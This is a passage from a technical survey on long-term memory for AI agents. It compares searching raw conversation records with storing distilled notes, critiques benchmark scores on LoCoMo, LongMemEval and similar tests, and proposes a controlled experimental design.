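About 94% of LoCoMo questions and 85% of LongMemEval questions require information from no more than two sessions. Memora's questions require many more, because the benchmark simulates activities that a person records repeatedly, such as spending and exercise. To judge whether a user is within a grocery budget, for example, a system has to add up purchases from many conversations.

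Even so, a search system may be able to read all the text needed for most of Memora's questions. If each session contributes one relevant passage of 100 tokens, the average quarterly question needs about 2,800 tokens, well within the 8,000-token budget used earlier for Priya's late arrivals. The question with 309 sessions would need about 31,000. Compression has a clear advantage only on the largest totals, unless the search misses some passages.

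Uddin and colleagues found that the six memory systems they tested offered only marginal improvements and often reused outdated information. They compared these systems with models that read as much of the history as fit in their context windows, but not with a search of the raw record. Memora's questions are more suitable than LoCoMo's, but without that comparison, its published results don't show whether search or compression answers them better.

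MemoryAgentBench tests a broader kind of combination by asking for a summary of a whole novel. Reading the latest 128,000 tokens scored 28.9, keyword search 19.0 and Mem0 4.8. Mem0 extracts separate facts and returns only some of them, so it loses parts of the plot at both steps. This is evidence against fact extraction for long narratives. A summary written in advance should suit the task, but we can't infer from these scores how a running summary of the novel would have done.

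### Constraints the request does not mention

The LoCoMo-Plus benchmark (Li, Guo and colleagues, *Locomo-Plus*, ACL 2026) removes the shared wording that makes the answers to most benchmark questions easy to find by search. A language model first wrote a two-line exchange revealing something that should affect later conversation, such as a goal or a worry. It then wrote a message from the same speaker, set at least a week later, that depends on this cue but avoids its nouns and verbs. Software removed pairs whose cue and message were too similar in wording or meaning, and people checked that the later message required the cue. The researchers inserted the remaining pairs into LoCoMo conversations.

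In one item, a speaker says they gave up sugary drinks after a cousin was diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. Months later, the speaker says they barely recognise the person who used to grab whatever sounded good without thinking about the consequences. A correct reply shows awareness of that earlier change. A search using the later message's words would probably miss the message about diabetes.

| Method | LoCoMo | LoCoMo-Plus |
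|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full conversation | 71.8% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o, full conversation | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o, A-Mem | 59.6% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o, Mem0 | 57.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o, naive retrieval | 45.3% | 15.6% |

Naive retrieval came last, as expected, but only narrowly. GPT-4o also failed on most items even when given the whole conversation, so finding the cue was not the only problem. The marking may explain some of the failures. The judge accepts a reply only if it acknowledges the cue or adapts to it, and a friendly reply to the remark about old habits could reasonably leave out a cousin's diabetes. Li and colleagues give a fairer example in their introduction. A user who wants no distractions before an exam later asks whether to start a new television series. This is fairer because forgetting the exam makes the advice worse, whether or not the reply should mention it.

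In *T-Mem*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve the problem at the point when memories are stored. Their system uses a language model to generate future situations in which each memory would matter. If a user says that a colleague has a serious seafood allergy, the system might store "choosing a restaurant for a team dinner" as a trigger for that memory. A later question about where to take the team then matches the trigger, and the system retrieves the memory of the allergy.

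T-Mem scored 74.8% on LoCoMo-Plus, compared with 48.6% for HyperMem, the next-best system. Three of its five authors also worked on LoCoMo-Plus, so they knew what kind of connection the test required. Still, the result is good evidence that work done in advance can help when the request has no useful search terms. T-Mem adds the triggers to the index, and the answering model still reads the original exchange. Guo and colleagues did not compare T-Mem with an agent that generates several possible constraints and searches for each one.

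### Schemas in psychology

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett used the idea of a schema to explain memory in his 1932 book *Remembering*. He asked people in England to read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", and retell it after various delays. Their versions became shorter and more conventional. Some replaced unfamiliar details with familiar ones, for example by changing canoes to boats. Bartlett argued that people reconstruct the past using schemas, which are organised knowledge from earlier experience.

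Tse and colleagues showed in 2007 that such knowledge can also speed up learning. Over several weeks, rats learned where in an arena to find each of six flavours of food. They then learned the locations of two new flavours in a single trial. Two days later, the researchers damaged the rats' hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming new memories. The rats still remembered the new locations, although such memories normally depend on the hippocampus for much longer.

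A schema such as "Priya avoids crowds and noise" helps an agent predict whether she would enjoy a festival she has never mentioned. But if she usually leaves concerts early, the schema could also lead the agent to report that she left a particular concert early when she didn't. The agent needs the original episodes to distinguish what happened from what would have been typical.

### Learning from examples

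MemoryAgentBench tests learning by giving an agent thousands of labelled sentences, such as bank customers' questions labelled by type of request, and having it label new ones. An agent can often succeed without learning a schema, by finding a similar sentence and copying its label. Keyword search scored 75.4%, not far below the 82.0% for reading the whole history. The search also retrieved ten chunks of 4,096 tokens, about 40% of the 103,000-token history.

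Extracted facts lowered RAW-RAG's score the most on this test, from 47.7% to 15.4%. The result shows that some compression is harmful, but the test can't show the value of a schema when the nearest example already supplies the answer.

### A fair schema question

A fairer question would require a habit that the user has shown many times and never stated. Suppose Priya has booked 24 work trips through her assistant over two years. Six of them look like this:

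| Purpose of the trip | Journey | Start time | Train Priya chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a talk in Bristol | 1 h 40 min | 1 pm | Evening before |
| Meeting a client in Edinburgh | 4 h 30 min | 2 pm | Same morning |
| Joining a team meeting in Leeds | 2 h 15 min | 11 am | Same morning |
| Running a workshop in York | 2 h | 3 pm | Evening before |
| Listening at a conference in Manchester | 2 h 10 min | 10 am | Same morning |
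| Presenting results in Cardiff | 2 h | 11 am | Evening before |

She now writes: "I'm speaking on a panel in Leeds at 2 pm on 9 October. Can you book my train?" The agent should book a train for the evening of 8 October, because she travels the day before whenever she speaks to an audience. Asking whether she wants to travel that evening would also show that the agent knows the habit.

Her other trips rule out simpler explanations. Distance doesn't explain the pattern, because she made the longest journey on the same day. An early start doesn't explain it either, because the workshop began at 3 pm. An agent without memory would probably book a morning train, and an agent that copied her last trip to Leeds would make the same mistake. A second request, for a trip to a panel she is attending as a listener, would identify agents that always book the evening before.

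A stored schema can answer the question in one line: "Priya travels the evening before when she is speaking." But a search agent could infer the same rule by looking up her past train bookings and then reading why she made each trip. If the relevant messages take up 300 tokens per trip, all 24 trips come to 7,200 tokens. The agent may not need to read about every trip. If nine of them involved speaking, six chosen at random would include both speaking and non-speaking trips about 96% of the time.

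A schema is therefore often easier to recover by search than an exact total, since a few contrasting examples can reveal a habit but can't give a precise count. Search is more likely to fail if the request seems complete and the agent doesn't check past trips. Search is also harder when the evidence comes from different parts of life. Priya's dislike of crowds appears in remarks about trains, restaurants and perhaps gyms, and no single query would gather them. A process that rereads the whole history is more likely to find the connection, which the agent can then reuse for later requests.

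The closest evidence comes from PersonaMem-v2, where a second round of retrieval raised the score by only 1.9 points, while the correct evidence would have raised it by 26. But a second round is a limited form of multi-step search, and the best memory system did only slightly better.

### Learned rules outside conversation

Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, tested learned rules using ARC puzzles, in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. An agent met 25 rules, each eight times with a new grid. Every wrong answer or request for a demonstration cost one point, and an unsolved puzzle cost the maximum of 16. The agent then faced 100 new grids that followed familiar rules and 100 puzzles with new rules. Lenton and colleagues measured how much memory reduced its spending:

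saving = (spending without memory − spending with memory) / spending without memory

If memory reduced average spending from 4 points to 1, the saving would be 0.75. These are the results for the model GLM-5.3 Flash:

| What the agent kept | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| The original demonstrations | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| A tested program for each rule | 0.81 | 0.05 |
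| Its own notes | 0.25 | about 0 |
| Its own notes, with expert instructions | 0.74 | 0.07 |

The agent had expert instructions to write a program for each puzzle, test it against the demonstrations and reuse it. The demonstrations serve as a raw record, and the programs are schemas. A tested program saved almost twice as much as the original demonstrations. But when the agent had to decide for itself what to write, it did worse than a system that just kept the demonstrations.

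The agent Lorica described had a rule for every puzzle but seldom received the right one, so poor notes were not the only reason for its low score.

Training gave a measurable advantage on new rules, but none of the stored notes or programs did. Lenton and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash, and it saved 0.29 on new rules and 0.57 on familiar ones. Part of the gain came from learning to use the software tools, and the method required a stronger model as a teacher.

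The puzzles are easier than Priya's booking in two ways. The agent can use each puzzle's identifier to find which rule applies, and it can check a proposed rule against demonstrations. For Priya's booking, the agent has to work out which habit matters from a request that doesn't specify it, and her habits may have exceptions.

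## Whether published scores can be compared

Mem0 scored 37.7% on LoCoMo when Zheng and colleagues tested it and 57.7% when Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit did. Its developers reported 68.5% for their best version in 2025, and Mem0's *AI Memory Benchmarks* (2026) gives 92.5%. The latest version works differently, which explains part of the last increase. But Mem0's scores vary by about 55 points, so a ten-point gap between two systems tested by different people is very weak evidence that one is better.

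### Two rankings from one experiment

Scores can conflict even within one experiment, as MemMachine and full context do in Zheng and colleagues' LoCoMo results. Among the eight entries there, counting SUMER before and after training separately, MemMachine comes second by F1 but sixth by the LLM judge. The full-context baseline comes seventh by F1 and third by the judge. The scores by question type suggest why:

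| Questions | MemMachine, F1 | Full context, F1 | MemMachine, judge | Full context, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41.09 | 21.37 | 33.70 | 46.69 |
| Single-hop | 48.18 | 27.10 | 44.35 | 63.02 |
| Temporal | 37.60 | 10.59 | 17.76 | 17.45 |

On temporal questions, the judge accepted 57 of MemMachine's 321 answers and 56 of the full-context answers, yet MemMachine's F1 was more than three times as high. A wrong date can share most of its words with the right one, so "8 May 2023" gets an F1 of 0.67 against the reference "7 May 2023". MemMachine's rejected answers must have averaged an F1 of at least 0.24, even if all 57 accepted answers had a perfect F1.

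The full-context model probably had the opposite problem and gave correct answers in long sentences. The judge's scores are therefore the better guide here, though judges also make mistakes.

### Why MemMachine scored 34% and 92%

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MemMachine*, report a judge score of 91.69% for their own system on the same 1,540 questions. They work at MemVerge, the company that develops it. Their test differed from Zheng and colleagues' in many ways:

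| | Zheng and colleagues | Wang, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge score | 33.70% | 91.69% |
| Answering model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Judge | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o-mini |
| Model used to index by meaning | Probably Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
| Second ranking step | Not reported | Cohere's reranking model |
| Messages retrieved | Up to 30 | Not reported for LoCoMo |
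| Neighbouring messages | Not reported | One before and two after each match |
| Searches per question | One | Several if needed |
| MemMachine version | Not reported | 0.2 |

Repeated searching made little difference, since MemMachine still scored 91.23% with one search per question. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with the older GPT-4o-mini lowered the scores to between 87% and 88%.

The full-context baseline involves no search, so it gives a rough idea of how much the search settings mattered. It scored 46.7% in Zheng and colleagues' test and, with GPT-5-mini, 91.7% in Wang, Yu and colleagues' test, a gain of 45 points from a different model, prompt and judge. MemMachine scored 90.5% with GPT-5-mini, 57 points above its score in Zheng and colleagues' test. Most of MemMachine's gain therefore probably did not come from its memory.

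The model given the full conversation also beat MemMachine in both tests, by 13 points in the first and 1.2 in the second. Wang, Yu and colleagues nevertheless argue that memory systems outperform full context even on conversations this short.

Comparisons between papers can hide differences in test setup. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* lists MemMachine at 88.12% on LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini, the same score that MemMachine's developers report for repeated searching. If the paper copied that score, RAW-RAG's 0.95-point lead over MemMachine could reflect differences between the test setups as well as between the systems.

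### Changing the settings around one memory system

Wang, Yu and colleagues also ran MemMachine on LongMemEval-S with 12 combinations of settings. These comparisons each change one setting:

| Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve 30 messages instead of 20 | 87.0% | 91.2% |
| Retrieve 50 messages instead of 30 | 91.2% | 89.0% |
| Use GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5 to answer | 89.6% | 92.2% |
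| Rewrite the search prompt | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| Add "user:" to the start of each query | 85.5% | 87.0% |
| Index each sentence separately | 87.0% | 87.8% |

Only the last change affects how the system prepares its memory, and it made the smallest difference. Wang, Yu and colleagues conclude that retrieval matters more than storage, and suggest that developers who extract facts may be working on the wrong stage. Their results don't support that suggestion, because none of the 12 combinations stored extracted facts.

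The best combination scored 93.0%. Because they chose it using the same 500 questions, it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

Changing the answering model can affect a score even more. Mastra, which keeps a compressed log of the history in the context window, scored 84.23% on LongMemEval with GPT-4o and 94.87% with GPT-5-mini. That gain of over ten points is larger than any in the table.

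### Missing questions and swapped labels

Two scores may also cover different questions. Zheng and colleagues say their results cover the nine conversations that SUMER didn't train on, which contain 1,349 questions. SUMER's scores are consistent with that number, but the scores for MemMachine and full context are consistent only with all 1,540. The extra conversation is too small a share of the benchmark to explain SUMER's 20-point lead over full context, but it could change a close result.

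Adversarial questions can cause a larger distortion. AutoMem, another memory system, got 100% on them because its developers' scoring program compared each answer with an empty reference and always found a match. If a system scores 80% on the usual 1,540 questions, adding 446 automatic passes raises its score to 84.5%. The developers found that the program also failed to match correct dates, and fixing this raised AutoMem's temporal score from 22.2% to 92.06%.

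Confusion over LoCoMo's question types began with its release. Zheng and colleagues found that the category numbers in the data don't follow the order in which the original paper describes the types. Category 4 contains the 841 single-hop questions, but *Field-Theoretic Memory for AI Agents* (Mitra, 2026) calls it multi-hop.

Wang, Yu and colleagues' comparison of memory systems mixes both labelling schemes. Mem0's overall score of 66.88% only works out if its "open-domain" score covers the 841 single-hop questions, its "single-hop" score covers the 282 multi-hop questions, and its "multi-hop" score covers the 96 open-domain questions. MemMachine's scores use the correct labels. Matching the questions changes the comparison:

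| Questions | MemMachine | Mem0, as labelled | Mem0, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 94.7% | 67.1% | 72.9% |
| Multi-hop | 87.6% | 51.2% | 67.1% |
| Open-domain | 70.8% | 72.9% | 51.2% |

Under the published labels, Mem0 appears slightly better than MemMachine at open-domain questions, but when both systems are compared on the same questions, Mem0 is almost 20 points worse. The rows for Memobase, LangMem and OpenAI's memory have the same problem.

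### The dispute over MemGPT

In August 2025, Letta challenged LoCoMo results that Mem0 had published for MemGPT, a memory system built by Letta's research team. The team said it couldn't find a way to load LoCoMo's existing conversations into MemGPT without substantially rewriting the code. It also said Mem0 hadn't responded when asked how it produced the numbers, and hadn't supplied a modified version of MemGPT that could read the data.

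Mem0 had presented the numbers as results from a genuine test of MemGPT. In its 2026 guide, Mem0 explains that two groups can report conflicting scores without either necessarily being wrong, because they may use different answering models, judges and ranking steps. Those differences could explain why two working tests disagree, but Letta had asked how Mem0 ran the test at all. Mem0 itself calls a score "a claim, not a result" if the evaluation code isn't public.

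Letta's 74.0% on LoCoMo comes from a newer agent than MemGPT, so it doesn't show what MemGPT should have scored. Letta also didn't rerun Mem0 for comparison. An independent run of MemGPT with public code would be the best way to determine its score.

Published scores for the same memory system can conflict. Zep reports 94.7% for its system on LoCoMo, but a competitor, ByteRover, measured it at 75.1%. ByteRover has published both 92.2% and 96.1% for its own.

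### Wrong reference answers and lenient judges

Penfield Labs found errors in LoCoMo's answer key that affect 99 questions. One reference answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and a caption describes a red sports car. The car's model name appears only in a search term for the stock photo, and memory systems don't receive that term. Another answer treats "last Saturday" as a Sunday, and 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

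A system that answered every question correctly would match the answer key on at most 1,441 of 1,540 questions, or 93.6%. Some published scores are higher, which can happen if a system makes the same mistakes as the key or if the judge accepts answers that contradict the key.

Penfield Labs' test of the judge shows that leniency depends on the kind of mistake. GPT-4o-mini, the usual judge for LoCoMo, caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date. But it accepted 62.81% of vague answers that identified the right topic and got none of the details. Suppose a system answers a share p of the questions correctly and the judge accepts a share a of its wrong answers. Its reported score will be

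p + (1 − p) × a

Suppose two systems each answer 75% of questions correctly. If the first system's wrong answers are all specific and the second's are all vague, the first will score about 78% and the second about 91%. This could distort a comparison between search and compression. A system that keeps the gist of a conversation but loses its details may tend to give vague answers, and so may a system that finds the right conversation but the wrong passage. Penfield Labs didn't measure which systems benefit most.

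Stronger judges also disagree. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MedMemoryBench*, simulate a year of medical conversations for each of 20 patients with chronic diseases. They marked the results with four different judges:

| Judge | Search by meaning | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 40.78% | 35.03% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.15% | 39.20% |
| GPT-4o | 43.30% | 38.93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.11% | 48.32% |

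Plain search ranks above Mem0's extracted facts with three of the four judges and below them with the fourth. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge hardly affects the ranking. Letta's memory system does come first with every judge, but the order of plain search and Mem0 depends on which judge is used.

### Best scores and remaining room

Mem0's guide lists scores that companies had published by September 2026. With results from Mastra, MemMachine, RAW-RAG and Mnemon added, these are the leading scores:

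| Benchmark | System | Score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | ZeroMemory | 96.1% | Its developers |
| LoCoMo | ByteRover | 92.2% or 96.1% | Its developers |
| LoCoMo | Zep | 94.7% | Its developers |
| LoCoMo | RAW-RAG | 93.7% | The study that introduced it |
| LoCoMo | Mem0 | 92.5% | Its developers |
| LongMemEval | Mastra | 94.87% | Its developers |
| LongMemEval | Mem0 | 94.4% | Its developers |
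| LongMemEval | MemMachine | 93.0% | Its developers |
| BEAM, 1 million tokens | Mem0 | 64.1% | Its developers |
| BEAM, 10 million tokens | Mnemon | 51.2% | Its developer |
| BEAM, 10 million tokens | Mem0 | 48.6% | Its developers |

Published scores may also be calculated differently. The percentage of correct answers on 500 questions is always a multiple of 0.2, so Mastra's 94.87% must come from another calculation, perhaps an average of its scores on each question type. Such an average would give the 30 preference questions as much total weight as the 133 multi-session questions.

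LoCoMo can hardly distinguish between good systems anymore. Given the full conversation, GPT-5-mini scored 91.7% in Wang, Yu and colleagues' test and 92.9% in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's, about the same as Mem0's latest version. Mem0 retrieves about 7,000 tokens per question, equal in length to a quarter to two-fifths of a LoCoMo conversation, depending on how the tokens are counted. A similar amount is less than 0.1% of the length of the longest BEAM histories.

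LongMemEval leaves slightly more room for improvement. Mem0 got 28 questions wrong, 16 of them multi-session questions. It made only two mistakes on questions about a single statement by the user or the assistant.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also report "memory saturation" on LoCoMo, by which they mean that accuracy falls as irrelevant and repetitive memories accumulate, not that scores are near the maximum. When they had GPT-5.1 add everyday topics after each LoCoMo session, the methods they tested did worse. This is evidence that LoCoMo's original conversations are unusually free of distractions.

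On MedMemoryBench, adding about 200 less relevant sessions per patient changed the ranking. The score for search by meaning fell only from 42.2% to 40.8%, while the score for A-Mem, which stores linked notes, fell from 44.8% to 29.3%. Search by meaning rose from sixth to third of 13 methods, less than a point behind the leader. A benchmark with few distractions may therefore make some forms of compression look more effective than they would be in ordinary use.

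### How much of a lead could be chance

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those that someone could ask. The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move with a different sample of the same size:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For a score of 94% on LongMemEval's 500 questions, this is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 500), or about 1.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 92% to 96%. The three LongMemEval scores in the table of leading results all fall within it.

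Comparing two systems question by question is more precise, because only the questions on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose Mem0 and MemMachine disagree on 25 questions, with Mem0 right on 16 and MemMachine on 9. Mem0's lead of 1.4 points then has a standard error of about 1.0, so it could easily be due to chance. Testers need each system's result on every question to calculate this, not just the overall scores.

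LoCoMo appears to be more precise because it has 1,540 questions. For a score of 92.5%, the formula gives a standard error of 0.67 points. But it assumes that the questions are independent, and LoCoMo's come from only ten conversations. If a system misreads one speaker's job, it may get several questions wrong. A standard correction multiplies the error by

√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the average number of questions per conversation, here 154, and r measures how similar the results within a conversation are. If r is 0, they are no more alike than results from different conversations. If r is only 0.01, the standard error rises to 1.1 points, and if r is 0.05, it rises to 2.0. In the second case, 1,540 questions are worth about 178 independent ones.

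Testers can avoid guessing r by scoring each conversation separately and measuring how much the ten scores vary. To compare two systems, they should measure how much the difference between the systems' scores varies across conversations, since a conversation that is hard for one system may be hard for the other.

On the longest version of BEAM, even before this correction, the standard error of Mem0's score on 200 questions could be as large as 3.5 points, which is more than Mnemon's lead of 2.6 points.

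Scores also vary when the same system is rerun on the same questions. Wang, Xu and colleagues ran ten memory systems five times each. In the version without distractions, the standard deviation between runs was 1.3 to 2.0 points. MemRL had a higher average than A-Mem but beat it in only three of the five runs.

### Attempts at common test conditions

Some recent projects try to remove these differences by testing every system in the same way. In August 2026, Cherif (2026), in *AgentMemBench*, compared five approaches:

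- keeping only recent messages
- searching stored messages by meaning
- building a graph of people and things mentioned
- summarising older messages
- adding web search to recent messages

All five used the same 491 questions, 200 of them from LoCoMo, and the same small Qwen model to answer the questions and judge the answers. Cherif also removed randomness from the model's choice of words.

Search did best on every measure of quality. On LoCoMo, it placed the right message among its top five results 57.3% of the time, while the other four approaches did so at most 0.5% of the time. But Cherif didn't hold the read budget constant. Search gave the model about 5,100 tokens on average, compared with about 300 for recent messages alone. The top-five measure may also disadvantage an approach that passes on unranked summaries.

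Cherif's judge checks whether each claim in an answer matches the retrieved text, so an answer that repeats an outdated message can score well. A separate F1 score compares answers with the reference answers. Search had the highest average F1, at only 0.156.

Mem0 has published its evaluation code, so testers can connect a different memory system and keep the same questions, prompts and judge. This makes Mem0's results easier to check, but a shared prompt isn't necessarily neutral. In Wang, Yu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini beat the larger GPT-5 with a short, direct prompt. They suggest that the prompt suited the smaller model better. Testing competitors with a prompt developed for one system may likewise give that system an advantage.

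The Agent Memory Leaderboard (2026) fixes the most conditions. Within each release, it tests every system with the same datasets, prompts, answering models, judges, resource limits and rules for combining scores. The text section has more than 6,000 test items from 32 sources, and separate sections cover images and software projects. The latest release, dated 19 November 2026, separates open-source, closed-source and commercial entries. Because the organisers fix these conditions only within a release, a higher score in the next release won't necessarily mean a system has improved.

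## How to design a test that separates search from compression

Most published comparisons, including the one between SUMER and Mem0, change both what a system stores and how it searches. A better test would change one at a time. Most parts of the design below come from existing studies, but the combination is a proposal and not an established benchmark.

### Crossing the store with the reader

The test varies the store and the reader. The store is what the system keeps: the raw record, distilled notes, both, or nothing. The reader is how the system looks for information when a question arrives, with one search or with agentic search. Every condition uses the same answering model, training and read budget.

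| Store | One search | Agentic search |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | The model gets the best-matching messages | An agent searches the messages repeatedly |
| Distilled notes | The model gets the best-matching notes | An agent searches the notes repeatedly |
| Both | One search covers messages and notes | An agent moves between notes and messages |
| Nothing | The model sees only the question | Same as one search |

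Comparing two stores in the same column isolates the store's effect, and comparing the two readers in the same row isolates the reader's. The other rows are controls. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that comparison with an agent without memory shows what memory contributes, while comparison with an agent given the unprocessed record shows whether distilling it added anything. Wang made a similar comparison between "both" and "raw record" by removing Mnemon's index.

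The effect of the store may depend on the reader, which statisticians call an interaction:

interaction = (gain from agentic search with raw record) − (gain from agentic search with notes)

Suppose the raw record scores 60% with one search and 75% with agentic search, while notes score 66% and 69%. Agentic search adds 15 points for the raw record and 3 for notes, so the interaction is 12 points. Both stores average 67.5%, even though notes score six points higher with one search and six points lower with agentic search. This result would mean that writing notes does in advance some of the work an agent can do later. If the interaction were close to zero, developers could choose the store and the reader independently.

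### Studies that vary the store or the reader

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, came close to this design. They crossed three stores with three search methods on LoCoMo's 1,540 questions, with GPT-5-mini answering throughout:

| Store | Search by meaning | Keyword search | Both searches, reranked by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks of three turns | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
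| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Session summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the search method matters most, because it changes average accuracy by 20 points while the store changes it by only 3 to 8. The table supports this less strongly than those figures suggest, because the stores differ by 13.3 points with keyword search, which also accounts for most of the 20-point range. The other two search methods differ from each other by an average of 3.8 points, about half the 7.8-point gap between the best and worst stores with either method.

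How well summaries perform also depends on the search method. They come last with two of the methods and first with keyword search. But each system retrieved five entries, whether short facts or summaries of whole sessions, so the amount of text differed. None of the nine combinations used agentic search.

*Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* controlled how much text the model could read. It compared six memory systems with three ways of dividing up the raw record, using eight search methods and eight text limits. With a limit of 1,000 tokens and the same search method, the best raw-record version scored 73.2% on LongMemEval-S and the best memory system scored 69.0%. On BEAM's shortest conversations, the scores were 57.7% and 54.4%.

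The raw record scored higher even where notes should help, such as on LongMemEval-S questions about facts that changed (88.9% against 79.2%) and questions that draw on several sessions (74.4% against 69.4%). Memory systems scored higher on abstention in both benchmarks, by 6.7 and 15.0 points. They also led on LongMemEval-S with a limit of only 200 tokens, and at every token limit when a very small model answered. Because each memory system kept its own search procedure, the study doesn't show how they would all perform with the same agentic search.

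Li and colleagues held the store constant and varied the reader. They tested one version of ReFind limited to a single search, and another that could repeat keyword searches but lacked ReFind's chat-specific aids, such as neighbouring messages and date filters. Repeated search without the aids scored lower than a single search with them on the shorter LongMemEval histories (78.7% against 84.7%), but higher on the longer ones (82.2% against 68.9%). If only one reader in a test has better tools, researchers could therefore mistake the effect of the tools for that of repeated searching.

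The value of a second search also seems to depend on the model. In He and colleagues' tests on LongMemEval-S, it added 2.0 points with Qwen3.5-4B, 3.8 with Qwen3.6-27B and 8.0 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's scores are whole numbers, however, which suggests it was tested on only 100 questions. He and colleagues also searched the memory systems' notes repeatedly. The first round found all the evidence for fewer questions than a first search of the raw record did, so notes might benefit from repeated searching too.

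*Remembering Through Change* (2026) varied the store and the reader in a memory system for text and images. Linking facts about the same person or object improved performance by 5.48%, and replacing agentic search with a single retrieval reduced it by 5.10%. The study changed each part separately, so it can't show whether the effect of changing one depends on the other.

### Making the comparison fair

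A poorly built store can lose for reasons unrelated to the choice between search and compression. When Mishra and Mishra replaced a summary that simply cut off old text with one written by a language model, success on changed facts rose from 0% to 100% in two subject areas and from 15% to 70% in the third. The test should therefore include at least two strong kinds of notes, such as a fact store and a set of topic pages. The raw record needs an equally good implementation. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, a better model for searching by meaning raised the raw record's LongMemEval-S score from 63.2% to 78.0%, from just below the memory system LightMem to well above it.

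Testers can leave every agent untrained, or train a separate copy for each condition on the same tasks, as Yang and colleagues did with Qwen3.5-9B. The training histories must differ from the test histories.

The read budget should cover all the steps of a search. Text would count against the budget when the agent first retrieves it, and testers would separately report how much of it the agent rereads. In the "both" condition, notes and messages would share one budget.

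The test needs more than one token budget, because more text can make answers worse. Wang, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Makes the Difference*, found that accuracy generally rose and then fell as they gave models more past messages. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, RAW-RAG's score changed little between 5 and 60 retrieved windows but was 14.6 points lower with 120 than with the usual 15. Budgets of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens would show whether notes help mainly when the model can read very little.

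### Preparing the histories and the notes

The histories should be coherent, like BEAM's, and come in several lengths relative to the context window. With a 128,000-token window, testers could use histories of about 64,000, 256,000 and one million tokens (half, two and eight times the window). They should build the longer versions by adding related events to the shorter ones without changing the answers. The questions and evidence would then stay the same, so a drop in accuracy couldn't come from harder questions.

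The model that writes the notes would receive sessions one at a time and in order, much as MemoryAgentBench feeds text to an agent in pieces. The model would never see the questions, and in the notes-only condition it couldn't return to an earlier session.

Developers should see examples of only some question types before the test. If they know that some questions will be about totals, they can instruct the writer to keep tallies, and the result will show how well they predicted the test. Scores on familiar and unfamiliar types should be reported separately. The test would also use MERIT's leak check and a rule from COMPACT-Bench, a benchmark proposed by Colaco and Lahjouji, that questions must not share distinctive words with their evidence.

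Finally, the results should include the tokens and time used to write the memory. On LongMemEval-S, *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* measured 114,000 tokens and 6 minutes per history for LightMem, compared with 2.7 million tokens and over three and a half hours for A-Mem. Testers could report total tokens and time per question for 1, 20, 200 and 1,000 questions per history, so readers can find the figures closest to their own use.

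### Deleting the raw record

Some organisations can't keep every conversation. For example, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that saved files in enterprise, education and healthcare workspaces follow the workspace's retention policy. The test should therefore include a condition in which testers delete each session 30 days after its date in the story, once the writer has processed it, but keep the notes.

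The raw-record system would then do badly on older sessions because of the test's rules, whatever the quality of the notes. Comparing the "both" system's scores before and after deletion is more useful. A small drop would mean that the notes hold most of what the answers need, while a large one would mean that they had mainly helped the system find messages. Deletion also prevents a later consolidation process from checking notes against transcripts, as Claude did to correct its *Pokémon* map.

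A user's request to erase information calls for a different test, because the notes should disappear too. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports a run on LoCoMo in which a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns, and deleting a message left the memories derived from it in place. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory created from it. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited five commercial agents with invented users, and all five still revealed some personal information after deletion.

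An agent that still gives the user's address from its notes passes the test after a retention period expires but fails it after an erasure request. Combining the two scores would hide both results.

### What each position predicts

The predictions below apply to agentic search and histories eight times the length of the window. "Leads" means a difference of at least five points, and "ties" means a smaller one.

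| Question type | Searching the record is enough | Distilling in advance is better | Keeping both is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stated detail | Raw record leads notes | Notes tie with raw record | Both ties with raw record and leads notes |
| Current value of a changed fact | Raw record ties with notes | Notes lead | Both ties with notes and leads raw record |
| Total over many sessions | Raw record ties with notes | Notes lead | Both ties with notes and leads raw record |
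| Constraint the request doesn't mention | Raw record ties with notes, because the agent checks without a prompt | Notes lead | Both ties with notes and leads raw record |
| Unstated rule applied to a new case | Raw record ties with notes, because the agent infers the rule from examples | Notes lead | Both leads raw record and notes |

The test results could count against each position. If notes score higher than the raw record on questions about totals and unmentioned constraints, searching the record isn't enough. If the raw record scores higher on single details and ties with notes on every other question type, distilling in advance isn't worthwhile. If adding notes to the record never raises the score by five points, there is little reason to keep both.

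Earlier results count against some of these predictions. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tested a search agent on questions that don't point to the decisive fact. The agent could plan, search and read for up to 15 rounds, but scored under 8%. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, the raw record led on changed facts, which weakens the case for distilling.

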